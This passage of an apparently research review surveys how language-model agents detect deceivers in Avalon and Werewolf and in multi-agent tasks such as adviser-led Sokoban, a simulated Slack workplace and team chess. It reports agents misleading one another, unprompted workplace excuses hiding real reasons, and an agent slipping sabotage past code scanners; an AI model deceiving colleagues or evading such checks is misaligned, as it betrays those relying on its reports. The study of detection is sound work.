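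The program in *CSP4SDG* needs no training. A language model converts the game log into a list of constraints. After discarding the role assignments that contradict a hard fact, the program scores the rest as follows:

score = w^(number of claims that would be true) × (1 + total weight of the hints that would be true)

Claims are firm statements such as "I am Percival" (a Good role that receives a clue about who Merlin is), and their weight, w, is much greater than 1. Hints have small weights, such as 0.5 for a leader's choice of team, 0.2 for a mild suspicion or a vote against a team, and 0.1 for a vote in favour. Another version sets each hint's weight by how much it reduces uncertainty about the roles. The program then turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each one by their total, as in the worked example.

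If w is 10, 45 mild suspicions carry as much weight as one claim, since 1 + 45 × 0.2 = 10. False claims count as much as true ones, so the scoring largely relies on claims being honest. The main results come from games in which no Good player lied about a role, which favours a program that treats claims as true.

The table gives the average probability, as a percentage, assigned to each player's true role. The language model is GPT-4o Mini, from 2024. The last column shows its results when it also received the program's probabilities.

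| Point of view | Random baseline | Program | Language model | Model with program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside observer, Avalon | 27 | 34 | 14 | 19 |
| Loyal Servant, Avalon | 33 | 60 | 13 | 12 |
| Assassin, Avalon | 58 | 61 | 13 | 44 |
| Innocent bystander, Mafia | 69 | 74 | 56 | 70 |
| Mafia member, Mafia | 100 | 100 | 59 | 89 |

The program is most useful to a Loyal Servant, a Good player with no special information. It adds little for the Assassin, who already knows who is Evil, or for Merlin. It scores 65 per cent for Merlin, compared with 61 per cent for knowing the two Evil players and guessing the rest.

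A Mafia member in these games can work out everybody's role from the rules, yet the language model gave the true roles an average probability of only 59 per cent. Much of its error must come from failing to keep track of what it could already work out, so its scores can't measure detection alone.

Giving the model the program's probabilities didn't fix this. From the Loyal Servant's point of view, the model scored 12 per cent, while copying the probabilities would have scored 60. On the third dataset, AvalonLogs, which contains no conversation, the model scored 39 per cent from the same point of view in six-player games with the program's help, and 29 without it. The program itself scored 39 using only hard facts and 42 with hints. The model could apparently use the probabilities when there was no chat to interfere.

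*CSP4SDG* also tracks accuracy from mission to mission. From the Loyal Servant's point of view, the program improved steadily from the third mission, while the language model barely improved or got worse. This suggests that the language model wasn't accumulating evidence. Larger models did little better, with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scoring 15 to 17 per cent from this point of view. The paper concludes that the problem is conceptual rather than a lack of capacity, but it didn't test any model trained to reason at length.

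### Supplying a belief during play

Gao and colleagues tested whether giving agents beliefs about players' roles changes the outcome of live Werewolf games. One DeepSeek model played all nine roles, including three werewolves. The agents' instructions included role probabilities tracked outside the model in 200 games and left them out in 200 matched games. The good side won 78 games with the probabilities and 41 without.

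This large improvement probably didn't come from better detection alone. When Gao and colleagues gave the probabilities only to the good side in 150 games, it won 25 per cent, not reliably more than the 21 per cent it won without them. When only the werewolves received them, the good side won 31 per cent. Werewolves already know who the werewolves are, so they could learn little from the tracker about whom to suspect, but its text may have made them play worse.

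The tracker also did little to help the good side. When only good players received its output, its top suspect was a werewolf 49 per cent of the time, compared with about 38 per cent for a random choice. On average, the probability it assigned to a player being a werewolf was only 4 percentage points higher for actual werewolves than for everyone else. The combined results for both sides look better because they include werewolves, who know for certain who their partners are. Gao and colleagues set the weights by hand, and a tracker that learned them from games, as GRAIL's network did, might be more useful.

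When only good players received the tracker's probabilities, their actions matched its top suspect 37 per cent of the time, above the overall agreement of 21 per cent. Gao and colleagues also tried a stronger instruction to follow the tracker. Agreement rose only from 25 to 28 per cent, and the good side won 36 per cent of 80 games instead of 41 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because agents followed the tracker only slightly more often, this test doesn't show how following it much more often would affect the results.

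The witch, a good player who can poison one person during the game, did make fewer mistakes. It killed a fellow good player in 22 of the games without probabilities and in 4 of those with them. It poisoned seven werewolves in each set of games. Even if each of the 18 avoided mistakes had turned a loss into a win, they would explain only about half of the 37 extra wins.

A simpler method asks agents to state their own beliefs, with no outside calculation. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five small models playing the good side in Werewolf. Their win rates, initially 14 to 24 per cent, rose by 1 to 9 percentage points. Persuading the group does harm if the target is innocent, and Qwen3 4B's win rate fell from 21 to 12 per cent when agents had to plan how to influence others without first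 stating their beliefs.

### Memory from one game to the next

In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) gave GPT-5.1 agents a chance to learn one another's habits over 50 consecutive five-player games of Avalon. After each game, the agents found out everyone's role and wrote notes about one another, which they received in later games.

The agents formed reputations for one another and used them when choosing teams. By the 20th game, Alice and Diana had received the most compliments, such as "trustworthy" or "reliable", in the notes, and Bob and Eve had received the fewest. In the remaining games, Alice and Diana joined approved teams 46 per cent more often than Bob and Eve.

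A good reputation is weak evidence of a player's role, because the software dealt new roles at random in every game. Knowing how a player behaves in each role could help. The agents' notes do make this distinction, calling Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was Good and never after games in which he was Evil. But the agents wrote these notes after learning his role, so the description may be hindsight. All the players also used the same model, so they may have had few lasting personal habits to discover. Some agents recognised the danger of relying on reputations. Bob, for example, warned that a trusted pair could be Evil this time.

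Ellawela didn't measure how accurately agents identified roles. Across games with five to ten players, the Good team won 20 of 60 games with memory and 12 of 60 without it. The difference of 13 percentage points is within the margin of error, so it's unclear whether memory helped. Bauer found that notes kept within a single game of Secret Hitler didn't improve performance.

### Training on wins and losses

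Training changes the model itself. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* describes training Qwen3 4B on Werewolf, Undercover and Insider. The model first imitated turns from games won by stronger models. It then played one seat alongside fixed copies of itself, against Gemma3 27B. It played each starting position eight times, and training reinforced its turns in the games it won.

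The researchers tested the model on these games and on three it had not trained on, Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon. The table gives percentages.

| Measure | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins, trained games | 33 | 57 | 81 |
| Wins, other games | 39 | 40 | 54 |
| Majority votes for a hidden opponent, trained games | 41 | 63 | 82 |
| Majority votes for a hidden opponent, other games | 38 | 47 | 64 |
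| Statements that nearly copy an earlier one | 19 | 19 | 43 |
| Majority statements that call for a vote | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Majority statements that cite specific evidence | 22 | 14 | 19 |

A page of strategic advice written by GPT-5 raised the untrained model's win rate by only about 6 percentage points on average. Training raised it much more, and part of the gain carried over to new games. The result for new games was less stable, though, and in a second run of the same training the win rate in those games reached 51 per cent and then fell to 38.

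#### How much of the gain is detection

The overall win rate covers games on both sides. After imitation learning, reinforcement learning raised the win rate by 17 percentage points when the model played the majority and by 22 when it played the hidden side, so much of the overall gain came from better deception. Against an opponent the model hadn't trained with, the hidden side's gain disappeared, but the majority's win rate still rose from 41 to 57 per cent.

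Majority players also voted more accurately, but this doesn't require better judgement from each of them. In Werewolf, the seer revealed an inspection in 63 per cent of its statements, up from 35, and villagers voted unanimously in 64 per cent of rounds, also up from 35. In one game, the seer said it felt suspicious that two players were pushing to target Shirley. The other villagers repeated this word for word, including Shirley, who referred to herself by name. They voted out a werewolf and won.

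This is sensible when the seer is honest, but it also means following an accusation, and a werewolf might exploit that by claiming to be the seer. The researchers didn't test trained villagers on cases where a trusted player's accusation conflicts with the record.

Spyfall and Chameleon have no seer, so a seer can't explain the better voting in those games. In Chameleon, players gave the secret word as their clue 20 per cent of the time after reinforcement learning, up from 5 per cent after imitation learning. This exposes the chameleon but also reveals the word. In Spyfall, the share of statements citing specific evidence rose from 1 to 21 per cent, which is a better sign that the model had learned to use the conversation.

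### Training on role identification

Wins are a poor signal for training detection because they also depend on other things. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded a model only for wins, its results in Werewolf rose to about 88 per cent and then fell to 38 per cent. Training on wins worked better for Qwen3 4B, perhaps partly because that model had first gone through a stage of imitation.

Training on wins did work for one role in Avalon, the Assassin, whose reward depends largely on the final guess about Merlin. The trained Assassin said less during the missions but won more often, which suggests it learned to identify Merlin rather than to argue better.

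Zhang and colleagues then rewarded models directly for identifying roles from partial game records. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B at the start and end of training. The Avalon figures are the percentage of players assigned to the correct team, and the Werewolf figures are F1 scores multiplied by 100.

| Record so far | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Avalon, mission 1 | 58 | 71 |
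| Avalon, mission 2 | 48 | 85 |
| Avalon, mission 3 | 41 | 80 |
| Werewolf, day 1 | 42 | 53 |
| Werewolf, day 2 | 38 | 68 |
| Werewolf, day 3 | 34 | 75 |

Before training, the model became less accurate as the record grew. After training, it was much more accurate with a longer record than with only the first mission or day. Evidence accumulation should produce this pattern, and a shrinking list of suspects can't explain it, because the list also shrank before training. But a simple tally of failed missions or accusations could produce the same pattern, and the figures come from the training curves of a single run. Other models also improved, by 6 to 11 percentage points in Avalon, although the paper still has a placeholder for one model's Avalon results.

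Better role identification seems to explain only part of the gain in complete games. Zhang and colleagues trained one model to play the whole good side in nine-player Werewolf, rewarding it for correct beliefs and for influencing votes. Its win rate rose from about 10 per cent to at least 95. Its beliefs improved at first but later became less steady, while its wins and influence kept rising. Against nine opposing models, it won between 72 and 96 per cent of games, though its beliefs had F1 scores of only 0.52 to 0.64. A team controlled by one model can vote together, so it can win often with only moderately accurate beliefs.

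### Reasoning at length instead

A model that reasons at length before answering may do much of a tracker's work itself and so not need these additions. DeepSeek-R1 nearly matched GRAIL without a graph, and it benefited from extra rounds in *SocialMaze*. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best detector that Saad and colleagues trained.

But reasoning doesn't guarantee good detection. As a Good player, o4-mini did no better than ReCon, which used an ordinary language model, and both became less accurate in the fifth round, when the record was longest. GRAIL remained accurate and produced less than a tenth as much text as any other agent. So a tracker can still be worth adding when a model is small or has to answer quickly. None of these experiments tests a leading 2026 model both with and without a tracker while it reasons at length, so they can't show whether the best models would still benefit.

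Longer reasoning also helps the deceivers. In Ellawela's games, Evil players let early missions succeed in 9 of 12 games at medium or high reasoning effort. At low effort, they did so in none of the 6 games in the same comparison and in 36 per cent of the other five-player games. While an Evil player waits, a tracker or a careful reasoner has no failed mission to use as evidence.

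## Deception among agents outside hidden-role games

In a hidden-role game, the uninformed majority's main task is to find the deceivers. Outside these games, an agent has another task, such as solving a puzzle or choosing a product, and has to judge other agents along the way. In experiments with such tasks, some models follow misleading advice much more readily than others, as they do in the games. Some agents also disbelieve honest colleagues, which can be just as harmful.

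### An adviser who may mislead

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Oktar and colleagues, 2026) uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so a bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. One language model plays while another advises it. A planning program gives the adviser the solution, so the adviser's own skill at Sokoban doesn't matter. The adviser is told either to help the player or to make it fail, by getting it to waste moves or push a box where it gets stuck.

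Robinson and colleagues define vigilance as ignoring an adviser who misleads and following one who helps. A player gains a point if it solves a puzzle despite a malicious adviser, or if it solves one with a helpful adviser after failing it alone. It loses a point if it fails with a helpful adviser, or if a malicious adviser makes it fail a puzzle that it had solved alone. Other games don't count, because they can't show whether the advice changed anything. The score ranges from −1 to 1:

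vigilance = (points gained − points lost) ÷ (points gained + points lost)

A player with a score of 0.76 gained a point in 88 per cent of the games that counted, and a player with a score of −0.52 did so in 24 per cent.

| Model | Puzzles solved alone (%) | Vigilance, malicious adviser | Vigilance, both kinds of adviser | Both kinds, after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
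| DeepSeek-R1 | 58 | −0.40 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78 | −0.42 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28 | −0.36 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 98 | −0.52 | −0.42 | −0.06 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast were almost equally good at the puzzles, but GPT-5 was the most vigilant model and Grok 4 Fast the least. Robinson and colleagues found no reliable link between skill and vigilance, though five models are too few to rule one out.

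The scoring exaggerates how far Grok is behind. Following good advice earns a point only on a puzzle that the player fails alone, and Grok failed almost none, so nearly all of its score comes from games with a malicious adviser. In those games, every model except GPT-5 gained a point only 24 to 32 per cent of the time. The scoring also favours weak players in these games, because on a puzzle they fail alone, they can gain a point but can't lose one.

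The last column shows the results when the player's instructions warned that the adviser might want it to fail. Gemini improved greatly, so it could resist bad advice but mostly didn't without a warning. Players that resisted malicious advice wrote more reasoning than they did when working alone. Those that failed a puzzle they could otherwise solve generally wrote less, perhaps because they accepted the adviser's plan without checking it.

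#### Newer models and everyday tasks

A later version of the study covers six models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, and three more practical tasks: finding a safe download among scam websites, choosing which code change to merge, and picking the best of several online listings. On average, the models succeeded 71 per cent of the time on their own, 91 per cent with a helpful adviser and 31 per cent with a malicious one.

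Robinson and colleagues also had the models estimate the value of the outcome each adviser was aiming for. Their estimates averaged +0.54 for the helpful adviser's choice and −0.47 for the malicious adviser's. So the models could tell good choices from bad ones when they rated them, but they often followed the bad advice anyway. Mittal's werewolves may have had a similar problem when they voted for the Jester despite instructions that warned against it.

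A warning raised the success rate with a malicious adviser from 31 to 49 per cent, but lowered it with a helpful adviser from 91 to 76 per cent. With software that uses the model's own estimates, the rates were 67 per cent with a malicious adviser and 74 per cent with a helpful one. An agent that ignored every adviser would succeed about 71 per cent of the time in both cases, so the software protected the models from bad advice but removed most of the benefit of good advice.

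### Excuses in a simulated workplace

A colleague can mislead others without saying anything false. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a company in which personal agents assign their employees to tasks over Slack. Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, want to avoid working with Bob because of past harassment, but one of them has to take the task with him. Each has told only a colleague, in confidence. Their agents' instructions forbid revealing confidences, but the agent chairing the discussion keeps asking for concrete reasons. Nobody tells the agents to deceive or to expect deception from others.

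Of the 135 agents using open-weight models that tried to avoid Bob, 107 gave false or misleading reasons. Only 41 made a false claim, and 8 of those claims were pure inventions. The other 66 used true statements to hide the real reason. Colleagues looking for contradictions would have found few. For example, Alice's agent usually asks for a task she is unprepared for, but she has said she is unprepared only in a private message.

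Taraz and colleagues give examples of agents doubting one another's stated motives in their written reasoning. A judge model could count these doubts, but the count would measure the agents' suspicion, not their accuracy. Since 79 per cent of these agents were deceptive, an agent that automatically doubted all of them would be right about four times in five. Alice's and Carol's agents also wanted the same task, so each had a motive to dismiss the other's reasons. Even an agent that correctly rejected an excuse might not have guessed that Bob was the real reason. To measure accuracy, researchers would have to check each doubt against the statement that prompted it and count the deceptive statements that nobody doubted.

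### Honest warnings in Four Bridges

In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) could check doubts in this way because they knew when a warning was honest. Four agents, each running a different model, choose among four rooms in a game built on Minecraft. Three rooms hold food and the fourth is the death room. An agent alone in a food room scores 2 points, two agents who share one score 1 each, and three or more score nothing. An agent that enters the death room loses a point. One agent learns from a private message which room is the death room, and the others don't know that anyone has this information. The agents have 35 seconds to talk, then another 35 in which they can both talk and choose a room.

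The informed agent was deceptive in 73 per cent of 392 games, by a broad definition that includes keeping silent. At least one uninformed agent entered the death room in 94 per cent of all games, but this figure is a poor measure of how well the agents detected deception. Agents score more when they spread out. If the informed agent takes a food room and the other three each take a different remaining room, one of them always enters the death room.

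Honest warnings usually failed to keep every agent out of the death room. At least one agent entered it in 88 per cent of the 79 games in which the informed agent was honest. Some of these warnings were only hints, but the figure was still 81 per cent when the informed agent named the death room outright.

About half of the 237 agents who received an honest warning questioned it openly. Claude Opus 5 did so most often, in 84 per cent of cases. Of the agents who voiced doubt, 44 per cent entered the death room, compared with 21 per cent of the others. These figures imply that about a third of the warned agents entered it, the same share as if they had ignored the warnings and spread evenly over the three rooms that the informed agent left free.

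Doubt may not have caused these choices. An agent that already wanted a room had a reason to question a warning about it, and models may differ in both how often they voice doubt and how they choose rooms. Casey and colleagues tested one explanation, that agents objected because the group had already assigned them to the death room. Only 15 of the 237 had that assignment when the first warning arrived, and 20 per cent of them voiced doubt, compared with 54 per cent of the others.

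#### Whether the doubt was reasonable

The agents had some reason to be suspicious, since a player who scares everyone else away from a food room can have it alone. But even a fairly doubtful warning was worth following. Suppose an agent can either take the named room alone or share another room with one player. The speaker knows the truth and is honest with probability h, and otherwise has made up the warning without knowing anything about the rooms. The probability that the named room is the death room is then:

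q = h + (1 − h) ÷ 4

Taking the named room alone is worth 2 − 3q points on average, and sharing another room is worth 1 − 2(1 − q) ÷ 3. The two are equal when q is 5/11, which means h is 3/11, so an agent should stay out of the named room if it thinks the speaker is more than 27 per cent likely to be honest. In practice, false warnings from informed agents must have been rare, because Casey and colleagues placed only one of the 392 games in their category for false statements about a room's safety or the speaker's own knowledge.

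In another version, all the agents learned that one of them, but not which one, knew the death room. At least one agent entered the death room in only 1 of 229 honest games. The warnings were clearer, because GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra now named the room every time they were the informed agent. But clear warnings had usually failed in the original version, so the agents must also have become more willing to believe them.

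A separate experiment suggests that the wording of a warning matters too. Casey and colleagues made Qwen3.6-27B more honest, either by adding a vector to its internal activations or by training it. Both methods made it behave honestly in more than 90 per cent of games. With the strongest vector, its warnings were longer, only 4 per cent of the listeners doubted them, and nobody entered the death room. After training, it gave one-line warnings, which listeners doubted 37 per cent of the time, and at least one listener entered the death room in 22 per cent of games. Listeners may have trusted the longer warnings because of their length or because they gave better reasons.

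### Telling a chess team to watch for an impostor

Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, measured how much suspicion harms a team when no member is deceptive. Four Gemini 3.1 Pro agents play chess as a team against a program. On each turn they receive four possible moves of different quality. Each agent analyses one move, reads the other analyses and recommends a move, and then the team votes. Some teams are warned that one member may be an impostor.

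The table gives the team's median advantage at the end of 20 games, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). An agent playing alone had a median of zero.

| Team | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Four honest agents | +198 | +46.5 |
| Three agents and a weak but honest player | +91 | +64 |
| Three agents and a weaker impostor | −116 | +72 |
| Three agents and a stronger impostor | −284.5 | +145 |

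The warning helped greatly when there was an impostor. When there wasn't, it set the team back by about a pawn and a half, and the agents wrote 57 per cent more reasoning on each turn. They assumed there was an impostor and began to accuse each other. If the team included a weak player, they accused that player, and some agents even concluded that they themselves must be the impostor.

There is stronger evidence that the warning made teams reason more than that it made their chess worse. Without an impostor, warned teams chose the best move on 66.9 per cent of turns, only slightly less often than the 69.1 per cent for unwarned teams. Le Mercier and colleagues found a significant difference between the two groups, but their test combined chess results with the amount of reasoning before the vote, so it can't show that the chess alone got worse. Warned teams also did better with the stronger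 impostor than with no impostor. Perhaps suspicion does less harm when it has a real target, but with only 20 games the difference could also be luck.

#### Reassurance and missed impostors

Telling honest agents that nobody looked suspicious also made them more likely to abandon a correct recommendation when the majority disagreed. In one chess experiment, each agent saw an outside detector's estimate of how likely each teammate was to be an impostor. The estimates were nearly always zero, and some agents took this as a sign that their teammates were good at chess. Agents who had recommended the best move against the majority gave in 85 per cent of the time when they saw the estimates, compared with 31 per cent when they didn't.

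Le Mercier and colleagues also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro complete discussions to judge from outside. Impostors made up at most a quarter of the agents but about 70 per cent of those the model accused, so its accusations were far more accurate than chance. But it could also be too trusting, and it missed 61 per cent of the impostors, mainly because it treated agents who argued for plausible moves as honest. When a warning made it watch its own teammates, the same model could instead be too suspicious.

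A much weaker signal became useful when the software kept a record of it. A small trained detector flagged the stronger impostors on only 34 per cent of their turns. In a version where the same agent remained the impostor throughout a game, the software removed any flagged agent for the rest of that game. It removed the impostor in 89 per cent of games and only one honest agent across all games, and the team's median advantage recovered to +262. Only the software kept this record, as the agents could not see earlier turns.

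### An accusation based on white space

Tekofsky, in *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, describes a false accusation in AI Village, a project where agents from several companies work together, each with its own computer and memory. Twelve agents were building a computer game. Each day, every agent secretly rolled a die, and any that rolled a 1 became a saboteur for that day. Saboteurs tried to sneak references to eggs into the game, and the other agents could vote suspects out for the rest of the day.

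GPT-5 was never a saboteur, but technical problems kept it quiet on the first day, which made the other agents wary of it. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to have found the word "EGG" in the pattern of white space in a script GPT-5 had written. Every other agent supported the accusation, and GPT-5 apologised as they voted it out.

The case combines several shallow heuristics. GPT-5's silence on the first day was no evidence of its role on the second, because each agent had rolled again for its role. The white space was scarcely any evidence either, because a determined search will find some pattern in almost any script, whoever wrote it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The unanimous vote added little evidence if the other agents just followed DeepSeek's accusation.

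The more capable agents sometimes mistook other agents' errors for sabotage, much as the warned chess teams accused their weakest player. The agents also wrote programs that scanned new code for words related to eggs. Claude Opus 4.6 got past these programs by using an egg's shape instead of a word. This was one informal trial, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

### How these settings differ from the games

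| Setting | How common deceivers are | Whether agents expect deception | What past behaviour they can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-role games | Usually 20 to 40 per cent of players | Yes, the rules guarantee it | Usually the public record of the whole game |
| Sokoban | The adviser is always malicious in some games and never in others | Only after a warning | Advice and moves within one puzzle |
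| Four Bridges | The informed agent deceives in 73 per cent of games | No | About a minute of conversation |
| Trilemma | 79 per cent of agents avoiding Bob | No | Shared messages, but not colleagues' private ones |
| Chess teams | None, or one agent in four | Only after a warning | Only the current turn |
| AI Village | Varies with the daily die rolls | Yes | Several days of chat and code, but roles change daily |

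The rarer deceivers are, the less suspicion a given behaviour justifies. Suppose a deceiver is four times as likely as an honest agent to behave in a certain way. In a game where two of the six other players are werewolves, that behaviour raises the probability that a player is a werewolf from 33 to 67 per cent. In a workplace where one agent in a hundred is a deceiver, it raises the probability of deception from 1 to 4 per cent. An agent that made accusations there on the same evidence as in Werewolf would mostly accuse honest colleagues.

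Whether a warning helps also depends on how common deceivers are. In the three practical tasks, a warning raised success by 18 percentage points with a malicious adviser and lowered it by 16 with a helpful one, so it helps on average only if more than about 46 per cent of advisers are malicious. For the chess teams, if the medians are treated as averages, the threshold is about 26 per cent of games with the stronger impostor and 45 per cent with the weaker one. Deceivers are probably much rarer than that in most ordinary work. Telling the agents in Four Bridges that one of them knew which room was the death room had a different effect, because it gave them a reason to believe an agent who warned them as well as a reason to question silence.

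Most of these settings provide too short a record of behaviour to show whether agents neglect a long one. Sokoban comes closest to a test, since the player can judge each piece of advice by what happened to the boxes after the previous one. Researchers could plant a single bad suggestion early in the puzzle and measure whether the player trusts the adviser less from then on.
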